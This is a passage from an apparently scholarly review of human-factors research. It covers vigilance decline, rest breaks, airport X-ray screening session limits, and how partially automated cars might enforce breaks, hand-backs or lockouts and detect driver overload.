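Ariga and Lleras argued in 2011 that people may not need rest to keep up their performance. In their account, performance declines because a goal weakens when someone holds it in mind without interruption. Briefly dropping the goal and taking it up again should therefore prevent the decline. If this were right, a momentary switch to something else could replace a rest break.

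Helton and Russell replied in 2012 with an experiment in which a brief interruption, without a chance to rest, did not stop the decline. In 2014, working with Ross, they found that a one-minute rest helped but a brief change of goal did not, and that the rest helped only when it came early in the task. Both results are evidence against the idea that a momentary switch is enough, but they come from one research group.

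Evidence from a longer change of task is harder to dismiss. In *Disrupting monotony while increasing demand*, Ralph, Onderwater and colleagues (2017) gave people a vigilance task that involved judging positions on a screen. Halfway through, some carried on, some rested, and some switched to a demanding task that was also visual and spatial. Switching tasks eased the slowing of responses, as rest did, although the overlap prediction implies that such a similar task should have been a poor substitute for rest. In a further experiment, people rated the intervening task as more demanding than the vigilance task on all six NASA-TLX scales, but they found the vigilance task more boring and their minds wandered more during it. This fits the underload account better than resource theory, because people benefited from extra work.

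The two sets of experiments conflict only on whether rest helps more than a change of task. In Helton and Russell's second experiment, people did better after any change of task than if they carried on, even when they switched to the dot memory task, which drew on some of the same mental resources as the oval task. Ralph and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between their groups, so neither kind of interruption helped people detect more targets. There was also a hint, at the edge of statistical significance, that the people who sped up most after resting missed more targets as a result.

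In all these comparisons, people stopped the main task during the interruption. Mishler and Chen's participants, by contrast, answered quiz questions while watching the road. The benefit of a demanding intervening task therefore doesn't justify letting a driver play a phone game while supervising the automation. It does suggest that having a real break may matter more than what the driver does during it. Schumann and colleagues cite a 2017 field experiment by Scholz and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion about breaks at work.

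### How long a break should last, and who should choose

A longer break does not seem to bring a proportionally longer benefit. Researchers at the National University of Singapore had 71 people listen to a tone every three seconds and click when one became quieter at the end. They worked for three 15-minute stretches, separated by breaks of one, five or ten minutes. Their estimated response time fell from 501 to 448 ms across the first break and from 498 to 459 ms across the second.

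Ten-minute breaks produced the largest immediate gain, but people then slowed down more steeply than after one-minute breaks. On average, they returned to their pre-break speed within roughly five to seven minutes regardless of break length, though individuals varied enormously. Detection fell by about seven percentage points between the first stretch and the last despite the breaks. Every group took breaks, so it is unclear whether detection would have fallen further without them.

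The Singapore researchers suggested that people return from a long break feeling more recovered than they are, and start at a pace they cannot keep up. They warned that a long break could be counterproductive where performance has to stay above a certain level, as it surely does in driving. If the same pattern applied to drivers, a few short breaks might be safer than one long one, but drivers would need them inconveniently often.

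Some older evidence is more encouraging. In the early 1960s, Bergum and Lehr found that two ten-minute rests during a 90-minute vigil improved detection. Their participants could rest away from the experiment, whereas those in Singapore had to keep looking at a cross on a screen. Drivers may well recover more by walking round a service area than by spending ten minutes in the driver's seat.

People could also choose how long to rest. In *'I need a break'*, Waldfogle, Garibaldi and colleagues (2021) gave one group this choice, a second group breaks of the same lengths, and a third no break. Performance declined in all three groups, distress rose and engagement fell. The people who chose their breaks made fewer false alarms than those who had no choice, but they had also become more reluctant to respond. That reluctance may help a baggage screener who keeps stopping harmless bags, but it could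 lead a driver to brake too late.

### Twenty minutes at the X-ray screen

EU law already limits how long some people may keep watching for rare targets. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), people who screen cabin baggage by X-ray should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, and then review none for at least ten. A matching rule for cargo applies only while the images arrive in an uninterrupted flow. Screeners have to stop reviewing images during the ten minutes but don't have to rest, and many spend the time on another job, such as searching bags by hand.

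Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, report an airport security expert's account that the time limit for X-ray screening is believed to come from vigilance experiments, where performance often fell after about 15 minutes. The limit did not come from research on X-ray screening itself. Basing drivers' break schedules on vigilance experiments would also mean applying their results to a different task, so it is useful to know how well the limit suits X-ray screening.

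Many airports use threat image projection, which superimposes a stored picture of a weapon or bomb on the X-ray image of a real bag. The system records whether the screener spots it and gives immediate feedback. Researchers can use these records to calculate a hit rate for ordinary working days, but they usually have no false-alarm rate. They therefore cannot tell whether a screener who misses more threats has become less able to detect them or more reluctant to report them.

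Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes*, first tested longer sessions in a simulation. One group of professional X-ray screeners took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening, while another screened for 60 minutes without a break. Detection did not decline in either group. The breaks reduced distress, though Sterchi (2023), in *Should Security Officers Be Limited to 20 Minutes of X-ray Image Screening*, describes the difference as small.

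The later field study tested this at an international airport for four months. Twenty-two screeners could work for up to 60 minutes at a time, while 19 others worked for about 20 minutes. Together they inspected 436,512 images. The groups detected almost the same share of the projected threats, 85.5% with the longer sessions and 85.7% with the shorter ones. Within the longer sessions, the hit rate declined only when screeners had many images to inspect each minute.

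Buser and colleagues proposed that airports consider limiting screening sessions to 30 or 40 minutes. The 15 screeners who answered a survey gave similar figures, saying on average that screening became difficult after 39 minutes and that about 32 minutes was ideal. However, screeners in the study could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged only 35 minutes. The longest sessions therefore came disproportionately from people who felt able to continue, so the results probably look better than they would if everyone had to screen for an hour.

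Other field data show that performance can decline sooner. Buser and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Meuter and Lacherez of sessions lasting up to 30 minutes. Detection was steady when images appeared slowly, but at more than 5.4 images a minute it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30.

Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, had by far the most data, with 1,482 screeners and 642,035 projected threats. Detection declined even within sessions of about 20 minutes, and more steeply when the load was high, but the decline was tiny. At the typical hit rate of 87%, their model implies a loss of about 0.3 percentage points for each standard deviation of time into the session. Working in a quiet room instead of at the noisy checkpoint raised detection by 1.14 points, and the differences between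 individual screeners were even larger.

So the 20-minute limit looks too strict for an average flow of bags and about right for a heavy one. That the suitable limit depends on load supports the overload account over the underload account.

This evidence does not quite support the idea that attention runs out, though. As sessions went on, screeners in the 2023 field study decided faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search, while those in the 2024 study spent less time on the images in which they missed a threat. If they had been running short of attention, they should have slowed down. Both research teams prefer Rubinstein's 2020 theory that people protect their resources, without quite intending to, by searching less thoroughly.

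If that is right, a break may mainly restore people's willingness to keep looking carefully. The short-lived gains in Singapore would fit this, and so would Mackworth's telephone call, which improved detection without any rest. A break would then be one of several ways to get the same effect.

### From minutes of ovals to hours of driving

A real pause probably does help, as the laboratory results suggest, but those results are a poor guide to how long and how often drivers should rest. In Helton and Russell's first experiment, students rested for as long as they had worked, and in the second for half as long. The screening rule also gives one minute of rest for every two of work. On that schedule, a driver would spend half an hour on breaks for each hour of supervising, which few people would accept. None of these experiments shows whether a 15-minute break would be enough after two hours.

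The students also worked faster, judging 50 ovals a minute, while the drivers in the 2019 simulator experiment judged 15 or 30 cars a minute. In Meuter and Lacherez's data, a rate of 5.4 images a minute separated busy screening sessions from quiet ones. Because the decline in screening depended on the load, results from the oval task may exaggerate how soon a driver on a quiet motorway needs to stop.

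Screeners, however, have advantages that drivers lack. They are trained for the job, and in the 2023 field study they had up to 20 seconds to decide about each bag. A projected threat appeared in about one in every 45 images, and screeners got immediate feedback on it. A supervising driver may go for weeks without a real failure, cannot pause traffic while deciding, and learns of a missed hazard only when something goes wrong. A driver's attention could easily fade sooner than a screener's at the same load.

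It is also risky to assume that recovery after hours of driving works like recovery after minutes. Schumann and colleagues distinguish micro-breaks of under three minutes, which mainly relieve a brief overload, from short breaks of three to ten minutes and meal breaks of 30 to 60 minutes. They warn that recovery may work through completely different mechanisms over different time scales. Someone three hours into a drive may be hungry, stiff or short of sleep as well as tired from watching, and a pause with a countdown would do little for most of these problems.

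It is hard to justify a fixed interval between breaks from this evidence, whether 20 minutes or two hours. The screening data suggest that drivers should take a break sooner after a demanding stretch than after the same time on an open road.

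## Enforcing breaks in a car

A car can easily stop a driver from supervising for too long by switching off its automated steering, but making the driver rest is much harder. If the automation switches off on a motorway, the driver has to drive by hand until there is somewhere to stop, and may continue by hand all the way home. The best direct evidence for interrupting supervision comes from experiments in which people took a task back from the automation, which gave them more to do. Under existing rules, drivers who stop paying attention lose the automation, but no law or production car appears to limit how long an attentive private driver may supervise.

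### Four kinds of interruption

A "break" could mean stopping the car, changing drivers, handing the driving back to the driver or locking the driver out of the automation. These differ in whether the driver still has to watch the road.

Stopping the car removes the monitoring load. The stop counts as a rest break if the driver parks and knows how long it will last. However, it lengthens the trip, and the driver has to leave the motorway and later merge back into fast traffic. If the car required an immediate stop, a driver might pull over on the hard shoulder, so the system would have to prompt the driver well before the limit and allow for the distance to the next service area.

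Changing drivers lets one person rest for as long as the other drives, which is far longer than most people would spend at a service area. However, many drivers travel alone, and a passenger may not have a licence or know how the system behaves. The new driver may also be tired, particularly at night.

A scheduled hand-back is a planned return of the driving task from the automation to the driver. The driver no longer has to supervise the automation, but still has to watch the road and now has to steer and brake as well. The hand-back adds no time to the journey, although it takes away some of the convenience the owner paid for. It also creates new risks at the two changeovers, because the driver may take the wheel late or clumsily and may later believe the automation is back on when it isn't. A countdown would help with the first problem, as long as the car didn't schedule the hand-back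 at a busy junction.

A lockout withdraws the automation as a penalty after repeated inattention. The driver then has to drive by hand, as in a hand-back, so a lockout doesn't provide rest either. It also doesn't measure load, so an exhausted driver who keeps watching the road for three hours will never trigger one. A driver who keeps reading text messages may trigger one within minutes, and then has to control the car alone straight after showing that they weren't paying attention.

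### A three-hour motorway trip

Suppose a driver has three hours of motorway ahead and uses partial automation whenever the schedule allows. The UK's Highway Code recommends a break of at least 15 minutes after every two hours of driving. The table compares this schedule with two more frequent ones. The two-minute breaks are about as long as the rests in Helton and Russell's laboratory experiments, and the ten-minute hand-backs copy those in the flight-simulator experiments described below.

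| Schedule | Interruptions | Longest spell of supervising | Rest | Manual driving on the motorway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute stop every two hours | 1 | 120 minutes | 15 minutes | none |
| Two-minute stop every 20 minutes | 8 | 20 minutes | 16 minutes | none |
| Ten-minute hand-back after every 40 minutes | 3 | 40 minutes | none | 30 minutes |

Drivers can easily tolerate the two-hour schedule, but the break comes very late. In Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton's 2019 experiment, detection had fallen after the first ten minutes. If the same happened on the motorway, the driver would supervise with poorer detection for well over an hour and a half before stopping.

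Stopping every 20 minutes gives almost the same total rest and interrupts the decline much sooner. But if leaving and rejoining the motorway took four minutes each time, the eight stops would add 48 minutes to the trip, compared with 19 for the single long stop. The driver would also have to merge back into traffic eight times. Few drivers seem likely to accept this, and those who refused would probably switch the automation off.

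If the benefit of each break lasted five to seven minutes, as it did for the listeners in the Singapore experiment, eight breaks in three hours would give drivers 40 to 56 minutes of quicker responses, compared with five to seven minutes from the single stop. These figures are only illustrative, because clicking in response to tones is very different from supervising a car, but they suggest that even a very inconvenient schedule could leave most of the journey unimproved.

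Handing control back to the driver looks more practical than requiring a stop, because the car keeps moving. But it helps only if a period of manual driving makes the driver better at supervising the automation afterwards.

### Taking the task back for ten minutes

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this in a flight simulation. Participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while automation handled the engine status. They also had to notice when the automation sometimes failed. This is fairly close to supervising a partially automated car, because participants were backing up a system that usually worked.

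The experiment lasted three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task from the automation for ten minutes and then handed it back. In another group, only the people who had been detecting too few failures did this. In the control groups, the automation kept the task throughout. Everyone detected few failures during the first 40 minutes with the automation. After the ten minutes, both groups in which people had taken over the task detected significantly more.

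*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), an earlier report on research for the US Navy, gives figures from an experiment of the same design by Parasuraman's group. The 18 participants, who had no pilot training, detected about 35% of the automation's failures before the hand-back. Afterwards, the two groups that had a hand-back detected about 62%. This is a large improvement, but the sample was small, with six people in each group if the groups were equal in size.

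Experienced pilots also benefited. In a separate comparison in the same report, eight pilots detected about 70% of malfunctions when they monitored the engines themselves, but only about 55% when backing up the automation. Training made people better at the task but did not protect them from the decline.

In a longer version of the experiment, people who had taken the task back detected about 60% of failures in the next ten minutes, compared with roughly 30% in the control group, but the gap narrowed over the following hour. Parasuraman's group therefore tried a second hand-back half an hour after the first, and performance improved again. They suggested that repeated hand-backs might prevent the problem indefinitely. Two hand-backs in two hours are too few to show this, but the result makes a regular schedule worth testing in cars.

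This result fits poorly with the overload account. Participants were already doing two manual tasks and supervising a third, and the hand-back made all three manual, so it probably gave them no rest. If they had missed failures because their attention was running out, ten minutes of extra work should have made them miss more. It seems more likely that they had come to trust the automation and stopped looking at the gauges, and that doing the task themselves drew their attention back to it. If so, a hand-back mainly counters complacency. It might not help a driver who has been watching the road through fog for 40 minutes, and could tire that driver further.

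An overloaded driver might still benefit. Greenlee and colleagues' 2024 comparison found a decline only in the automated drives, so a driver might watch the road better during the hand-back, even if nothing carried over afterwards. But nobody in that comparison switched from supervising to manual driving partway through, so we can't tell how quickly someone who had already declined would improve.

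### How often to switch

Frequent hand-backs could themselves worsen performance. In another experiment in Morrison's report, automation could take over the tracking task for two minutes at a time. In some sessions participants chose when this happened, and in others a computer followed the pattern another participant had chosen. Control switched three to ten times in 20 minutes. Performance was worse in sessions with more switches. Any harm from switching also seemed smaller when participants chose the timing.

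These results were preliminary, and people who were struggling may have asked for help more often, which would make switching look more harmful than it was. The switching rate was also much higher than any car would need. Even eight hand-backs in a three-hour trip would mean only about two changeovers every 20 minutes, counting the returns to automation.

An experiment with longer cycles found no such drop in performance. Twenty-four people controlled every task for ten minutes, had automation take over part of the work for ten minutes, and then took everything back. On average, they performed just under 4% better after taking everything back than they had before the automation took over, although they were still learning the tasks.

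It is less clear who should decide when a hand-back happens. Parasuraman's group compared hand-backs on a fixed schedule with hand-backs only for people who were performing badly, and both helped about equally. If that also held in cars, a simple timer could replace some complicated equipment that measures the driver's state. In a further experiment, some of the people who were performing badly could refuse the hand-back, and early results showed no clear advantage to either allowing refusal or not. Drivers should probably be able to postpone a hand-back, since the car may not detect that a lorry is about to pull out.

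### Evidence from conditional automation

Researchers have studied breaks and other countermeasures more often in conditional automation (Level 3), where drivers may stop watching the road until the car signals them to take over. *How to Counteract Driver Fatigue during Conditional Automated Driving* (Loew, Kurpiers and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 such studies. Only two looked at changes to the driving itself, while the other ten mostly gave drivers something else to do, such as a quiz, a film or a phone conversation.

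One of those two studies, by Bourrelly and colleagues, is the closest to a test of scheduled hand-backs. Thirty people in a driving simulator went through automated phases of 10, 60 and 10 minutes, in that order, and had to take over at the end of each. After the long phase, they were more fatigued, took longer to put their hands on the wheel and their feet on the pedals, and swerved more sharply to avoid an obstacle. Bourrelly and colleagues recommended more frequent takeovers.

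Participants' fatigue did not differ significantly between the two short phases, even though the final one came after the long phase. If fatigue had simply built up over the whole journey, it should have been worst at the end. The result suggests that taking control after the hour had helped, or at least that the effect of the long phase wore off quickly. But the participants spent the automated phases watching a film of their choice. Having to look up from a film is a different problem from having watched the road for an hour, so the study provides little evidence about whether Level 2 drivers would notice more hazards between hand-backs.

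In the other study, Weinbeer and colleagues asked 31 people for their opinions after a test drive. Participants found it more acceptable for the car to respond to a tired driver by moving to the slow lane and no longer changing lanes than by suggesting a rest area and a break. Opinions are a weak guide to what people would do, but this is a bad sign for any system that depends on drivers agreeing to stop.

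Most of the ten studies of other activities found that the activities reduced fatigue. For example, in a study by Miller and colleagues, people who monitored the automation showed more signs of fatigue than people who read or watched a video, even though the automated drive lasted only eight and a half minutes. A Level 2 driver can't watch a film while supervising, but could watch one in a parked car.

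However, reducing fatigue rarely made drivers respond faster. Miller and colleagues found no significant difference in reaction time, and most of the other studies that measured takeovers found no clear improvement. Short drives and small samples may have hidden a real benefit. Still, a break that makes drivers feel or look more awake may not make them better at avoiding a crash, so tests of breaks in cars should measure both alertness and crash avoidance.

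### Truck drivers' compulsory breaks

Truck drivers are already required by law to take breaks. EU rules require a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving, and drivers may split the break into 15 minutes followed by 30. US rules require most drivers of goods vehicles to take a 30-minute break after eight hours of driving. Since 2020, they have been allowed to spend that break on other work, such as paperwork, instead of resting. Neither rule would require a break on a three-hour trip.

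The best-known evidence that these breaks help comes from manual driving. In a study published in 2011, Blanco and colleagues at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute recorded nearly 100 American truck drivers at work. The rate of safety-critical events fell by roughly 30 to 50% in the hour after a break, depending on the kind of break, and off-duty breaks helped the most. Most of these events were near misses or smaller errors; crashes are too rare to compare reliably in a study of that size.

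This is encouraging because the drivers were on real roads and the benefit was large. However, drivers partly chose when to stop, and the road and traffic may have been different afterwards. The breaks may also have helped for reasons other than relief from watching. The result supports stopping on long drives, whether or not the automation is on, but it doesn't show that someone who has supervised a car for 20 minutes needs to stop.

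Truck rules also depend on checks. In the EU, a device called a tachograph records when the driver is driving, and inspectors can examine the record. A Level 2 car could easily count how long its automation has been on, but private drivers have no employer or inspector to look at the figures, so the car itself would have to enforce the limit.

### People paid to supervise

Companies that test self-driving prototypes employ safety operators, who sit in the driver's seat and take over when the software makes a mistake. Their job is very similar to supervising a Level 2 car, except that an employer can train them, plan their shifts and watch recordings of them at work. SAE International's J3018 gives guidance on testing prototypes on public roads, and the British Standards Institution's (BSI) PAS 1884 is a guide for organisations that use safety operators. Neither is a law in itself or applies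 to somebody driving their own car.

The fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, involved a kind of distraction that scheduled breaks may not prevent. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software did not correctly identify her as a pedestrian. The safety operator could still have braked, but according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), she had repeatedly looked at her phone during the trip and only looked up about a second before the impact.

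The automation had been on for 19 minutes, so even the strict schedule of one break every 20 minutes would not yet have interrupted the driver. She was also distracted, so the crash is not an example of an attentive driver running out of mental resources. It is plausible that she turned to her phone because the job gave her too little to do, but one crash can't settle that, and a phone can be tempting under any load.

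The NTSB also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The remaining operator had to watch the road and deal with messages on a screen. A second person could have shared that work, and might have made it harder for the operator to watch a phone unnoticed. When Uber resumed testing on public roads at the end of 2018, it put two people in each car again.

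Two operators can take turns driving, and they can also both watch at the same time, which breaks don't allow. Few private drivers can arrange for a second operator. A passenger may well look at the road now and then, but has no duty to do so and can't reach the brake pedal.

### Warnings that advise a stop

Private drivers are mostly advised, rather than forced, to take breaks. According to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026), many safety systems have been mandatory in newly registered cars and vans since 2024, and further requirements, including a warning for distracted drivers, took effect on 7 July 2026. The earlier requirements include a drowsiness warning, which under the EU's technical rules has to warn drivers who reach level 8 of the nine-level Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, at which a person needs some effort to stay awake.

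Many of these systems display a coffee cup and suggest a break. This could lead to real rest, but drivers can ignore the suggestion, and the car is not required to check whether they stopped. There is little public evidence on how many drivers stop. A driver may instead open a window or turn up the music, but the effects of such common remedies wear off within 10 to 20 minutes, according to research that Loew and colleagues cite.

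A driver who is overloaded but wide awake may never trigger a drowsiness warning. Some warning systems also infer drowsiness from how the driver steers, so they have much less information when the automation is steering.

### Lockouts in law and in cars

Lockouts are the main case in which a car takes the automation away without the driver's agreement. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the international rules for approving Level 2 systems, requires one after prolonged or repeated inattention. If the driver looks away at more than walking pace, the car must within five seconds show a visual request to look back at the road, together with a sound or some other signal unless the driver has clearly seen the request. If the driver keeps looking away, the car must make the request more insistent within another three seconds, and within a further ten start a "driver unavailability response",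 which would normally bring the car to a stop.

The system must lock the driver out, at the latest, once the driver's inattention has led to more than one of these responses. The driver then can't reactivate it for the rest of the "start/run cycle", which in most cars lasts until the driver switches the car off and on again. Manufacturers may impose the lockout sooner. But the rule doesn't require any rest, so under that minimum a driver could pull into a lay-by, restart the car and be supervising the system again a minute later.

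Chinese regulators have considered a fixed waiting time. According to China Daily's *China proposes national safety standards for level-2 driver assistance systems*, a September 2025 draft said cars would have to disable the driver assistance system for at least 30 minutes if the driver repeatedly looked away or let go of the wheel, or if the driver's disengagement had triggered the car's emergency response. Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026) reports that the April 2026 version still required a lockout but mentions only "a specified duration". Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that the final standard will take effect on 1 January 2027 but does not mention how long a lockout must last.

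Thirty minutes would be long enough for a proper rest if the driver spent it in a car park. Nothing in these descriptions requires the driver to stop, so many would presumably drive manually until the automation became available again.

Some manufacturers introduced lockouts without waiting for these rules. For years, Tesla's Autopilot has disabled automatic steering for the rest of a drive after a driver ignores repeated warnings, and Tesla can suspend it for longer if this keeps happening. General Motors' Super Cruise can lock out an inattentive driver until the car restarts. These penalties may well persuade drivers to watch the road instead of their phones, but the extra supervising would add to an overloaded driver's work instead of giving them a break.

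UNECE's regulation states that driver monitoring looks for physical signs of disengagement and can't yet directly assess whether the driver's mind is on the road. Manufacturers must also have a way to check on drivers who have given no input for a long time, for example by looking for signs of drowsiness, but the monitoring rules set no maximum time for a driver who keeps passing the checks. The regulation's introduction describes these systems as reducing the driver's workload, which may explain why it doesn't treat supervision as work that needs a limit. A proposed amendment from WP.29, the UN forum that writes vehicle regulations, would strengthen the monitoring of disengagement (*UN R171*, 2026).

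Setting a time limit would be technically simple. The car could count the minutes of supervision, warn the driver well before the limit and, once the limit was reached, keep the automation off until the car had been parked for long enough. Drivers could still avoid the break by driving manually, and whether that would be safer depends on why they needed a break. Manual driving may suit a driver who has become complacent, but it is a poor substitute for rest if the driver is short of sleep.

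## Can a car detect that its driver is overloaded?

Cars on sale today can detect that a driver is looking away from the road or closing their eyes, but not that a driver who is watching the road has too much to watch. In the laboratory, the heart, skin, pupils and brain change when people work harder mentally, but these changes also have other causes, including tiredness and boredom. Many experiments also create mental load with an extra task, such as remembering numbers, so a detector trained on them might not recognise a driver who is struggling to supervise the automation.

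### From a signal to a decision

A detector needs five steps to get from a sensor to an action: signal, feature, calibration, classifier and decision. Heart-rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, is a convenient example because it usually falls when people concentrate hard.

The signal is the timing of each heartbeat, which a chest strap or wristband can record. Software then reduces the signal to a feature, a number that summarises a stretch of time. One common feature is the root mean square of successive differences (RMSSD):

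RMSSD = √(sum of the squared differences between neighbouring intervals ÷ number of differences)

Suppose four consecutive intervals between heartbeats last 800, 850, 810 and 840 milliseconds. The differences between each interval and the next are 50, 40 and 30, and their squares sum to 5,000. Dividing by three and taking the square root gives about 41 ms.

An RMSSD reading means little on its own because normal values vary widely between people, so calibration compares it with the driver's own baseline. If a driver's RMSSD averages 50 ms with a standard deviation of 6 ms, a reading of 41 ms is 1.5 standard deviations below their average.

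The classifier is a rule that turns one or more calibrated features into an estimate, such as a 70% probability of overload. Developers usually have software learn this rule from recordings labelled "high load" or "low load". At the decision step, the car either acts on this estimate or waits for stronger evidence. A lower threshold for acting catches more overload but causes more false alarms.

Calibration is difficult because the baseline should come from a time when the driver is not overloaded, and the car can't yet detect when that is. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), part of a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, allows systems that detect drowsiness and other impairment up to ten minutes to learn at the start of each journey. An overload detector that used all ten minutes would finish learning too late to catch the first decline in Greenlee,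 DeLucia and Newton's 2019 experiment, where drivers' hazard detection had fallen after the first ten minutes. If the journey began in heavy rain and traffic, the detector might also learn to treat a high load as normal.

Labelling the training data is harder still, because researchers can only infer when drivers were overloaded from the difficulty of the task, the driver's performance or the driver's own ratings. These measures can conflict, as in the 2019 experiment, where the groups performed differently but gave similar workload ratings.

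Overload means that the task demands more attention than the driver can supply, so a car would have to measure both amounts to detect it. Langer, Abendroth and Bruder similarly argue in *Driver Condition Detection* that a system could identify inattentiveness with confidence only if it could determine how much attention the situation requires and how much the driver is giving, which they say technical measurements can't establish. A racing heart might show that a driver is working hard, but that driver may still be coping.

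### What else changes each signal

The table lists the main candidates. The changes under load are typical ones, and individuals may differ.

| Signal | Usual change under higher mental load | Other causes of change | Difficulty in a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil size | Pupils widen | Light, fatigue, emotion | Brightness changes constantly |
| Heart rate and its variability | Rate rises, variability falls | Stress, speech, breathing, caffeine, medication | The most accurate sensors touch the skin |
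| Skin conductance | Rises as people sweat slightly more | Heat, surprise, excitement | The sensor has to touch the skin |
| EEG theta power at the front of the head | Rises | Fatigue | The driver has to wear electrodes |
| EEG alpha power towards the back of the head | Falls | Fatigue and closed eyes raise it | The driver has to wear electrodes |
| Gaze spread | Narrows towards the road ahead | Road layout, traffic, drowsiness | A camera can measure it, but needs a clear view of the eyes |

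Pupil size is an attractive measure of mental load because a camera can record it without touching the driver. But mental effort typically widens the pupil by only a fraction of a millimetre, while a change from bright sunlight to darkness can widen it by several millimetres. Entering a tunnel could therefore register as a sudden increase in load. Software could try to correct for brightness, but it would need an estimate of how much light was reaching the driver's eyes, which depends partly on where the driver is looking.

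Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity from the scalp. Theta power is the strength of that activity at about 4 to 8 cycles a second, and alpha power is its strength at about 8 to 12. Light affects EEG less than some other measures, but theta power tends to rise both with effort and with mental fatigue. A high theta reading could therefore mean that a driver is overloaded or is tired from having too little to do.

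Gaze spread has a different weakness, which is that load may narrow it in some tasks and widen it in others. A review published by the European Commission describes a measure called percentage road centre, the share of a minute that the driver spends looking within eight degrees of the centre of the road. This share often increases when people do a demanding mental task while driving, because they look less at mirrors and the roadside. Supervising the automation could have the opposite effect, since a driver who is working hard to find hazards that may appear at junctions on both sides should look around more. A classifier trained to associate load with a fixed stare might then rate this driver's load as low.

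Steering and lane-keeping often deteriorate when drivers are tired or distracted, but they reveal little about the driver while the automation is steering.

Combining signals should help a car distinguish overload from causes that affect only some of the signals. Darkness, for example, widens the pupils without raising skin conductance. Combining signals helps less when another cause affects several of them together. An argument with a passenger could raise the driver's heart rate and skin conductance and widen the pupils without making the traffic harder to watch.

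### Testing spare attention

The car could also test the driver directly. In the detection response task, described in the international standard ISO 17488, the driver receives a signal every three to five seconds from a small light, a vibration or a tone, and presses a switch attached to one finger as soon as they notice it. Responses between 100 milliseconds and 2.5 seconds after the signal count as hits, and researchers compare hit rates and average response times between conditions. A driver who is using most of their attention on the road should have less to spare for the signal, and so respond late or miss it.

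Measuring how quickly drivers respond to a repeated signal works well for comparing two navigation systems, because researchers can average hundreds of responses. A car would have to judge one driver within a minute or so, and with one signal every four seconds it would get about 15 responses a minute. If a driver's response times typically varied by 150 milliseconds, the average of 15 would be uncertain by about 39 milliseconds (150 ÷ √15). A slowdown of 50 milliseconds would be hard to distinguish from normal variation.

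The task would also add about 900 button presses to each hour of supervising. These might further overload a busy driver, or keep a bored driver alert and so hide the problem, as McWilliams and Ward suspected of other reaction tasks. A slow response would still not show whether the driver was overloaded or inattentive.

### Load from supervising

Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the road*, recorded brain activity during manual and partially automated driving. Twenty-eight people drove a simulator at night for an hour by hand, steering against gusts of wind, and supervised partial automation for another hour. In both drives, a parked car appeared every four to six seconds, and they had to press a button if it stuck out into their lane, which 12 to 15% of the cars did.

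Alpha and theta power were higher when participants supervised the automation than when they drove manually, and so was power in the faster beta band (13 to 26 cycles a second in this study). Their eyes were also closed two to three times as much, by the researchers' measure. They rated the workload of supervising at 7.0 out of 20, compared with 8.2 for manual driving. Scanlon and colleagues concluded that supervising left people underloaded and more fatigued.

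Higher theta power can accompany a higher workload, but in these results it accompanied a lower rated workload. A detector that treated high theta power as a sign of overload could have tried to reduce the workload of people who already had too little to do. Alpha power and eye closure would have helped to correct this mistake, since both suggested fatigue.

It is also unclear whether the supervising drivers needed help. They judged almost 99% of the parked cars correctly in both drives, and their response times did not differ significantly between the drives in any ten-minute period. The brain measurements may have warned of a decline that would have come later, or they may have shown only that people can be drowsy and still do an easy task. The drivers made too few errors for the experiment to distinguish between these possibilities.

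Scanlon and colleagues argued that EEG detects falling vigilance sooner than other measures. With a conventional cap of 24 electrodes, alpha power rose significantly by the second ten minutes, while eye closure did not clearly rise until the third. But few people would wear the cap in their own car. The researchers also tested a more practical set of ten electrodes that sticks to the skin around one ear and on the face. With those, alpha power did not rise significantly until the third ten minutes, no sooner than eye closure, which a camera can measure. The forehead channel also failed or was too noisy in six of the 27 people with usable data.

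The study compared averages and did not try to classify individual drivers. Alpha power differed between the two drives by 1.2 decibels with the smaller set of electrodes. This is a clear difference across 27 people, but it doesn't show that a car could use alpha power to tell whether a particular driver was overloaded in a given minute.

### Load from a side task

Researchers studying conditional automation (Level 3), where drivers don't have to supervise, often create load with a memory task called the n-back. In the 2-back version, participants hear or see a series of items and say whether each one matches the item two places earlier. Researchers can easily make this task harder, so it is a convenient way to produce data labeled "high load".

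*Effect of cognitive load on drivers' State and task performance* (Melnicuk, Thompson and colleagues, 2021) tested 42 people in a driving simulator. While the car drove itself, participants wore a consumer heart-rate strap and did an on-screen n-back memory task at three levels of difficulty. The researchers concluded that heart measurements from such a device can indicate how much load the task imposes. After a harder task, participants' lane-keeping also took longer to settle once they had taken over, up to 22 seconds.

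The heart measurements took 20 to 30 seconds to settle after a planned takeover. A car that read the driver's heart rate during that time would partly be measuring the effort or stress of the takeover. This matters for any detector that has to work just after a change of control, when a driver may most need help.

A similar experiment, *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, July 2026), had a more awkward result. It tested 38 drivers in a simulator. While the car drove itself, they had nothing else to do, held a conversation or did a spoken 2-back task. A voice then told them to take control because either a pedestrian had walked into the road or a crashed car was blocking a lane. Each driver experienced all six combinations of activity and hazard.

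Workload ratings and skin conductance both fell with the 2-back memory task, although they should have risen if the task increased load. In the pedestrian scenario, the model's estimates for mental demand and effort were about a third lower after the 2-back task than after no task, and the number of skin-conductance responses was almost 60% lower. A detector that had learned to treat the 2-back condition as "high load" would have classified drivers as highly loaded when they rated their own workload as lower.

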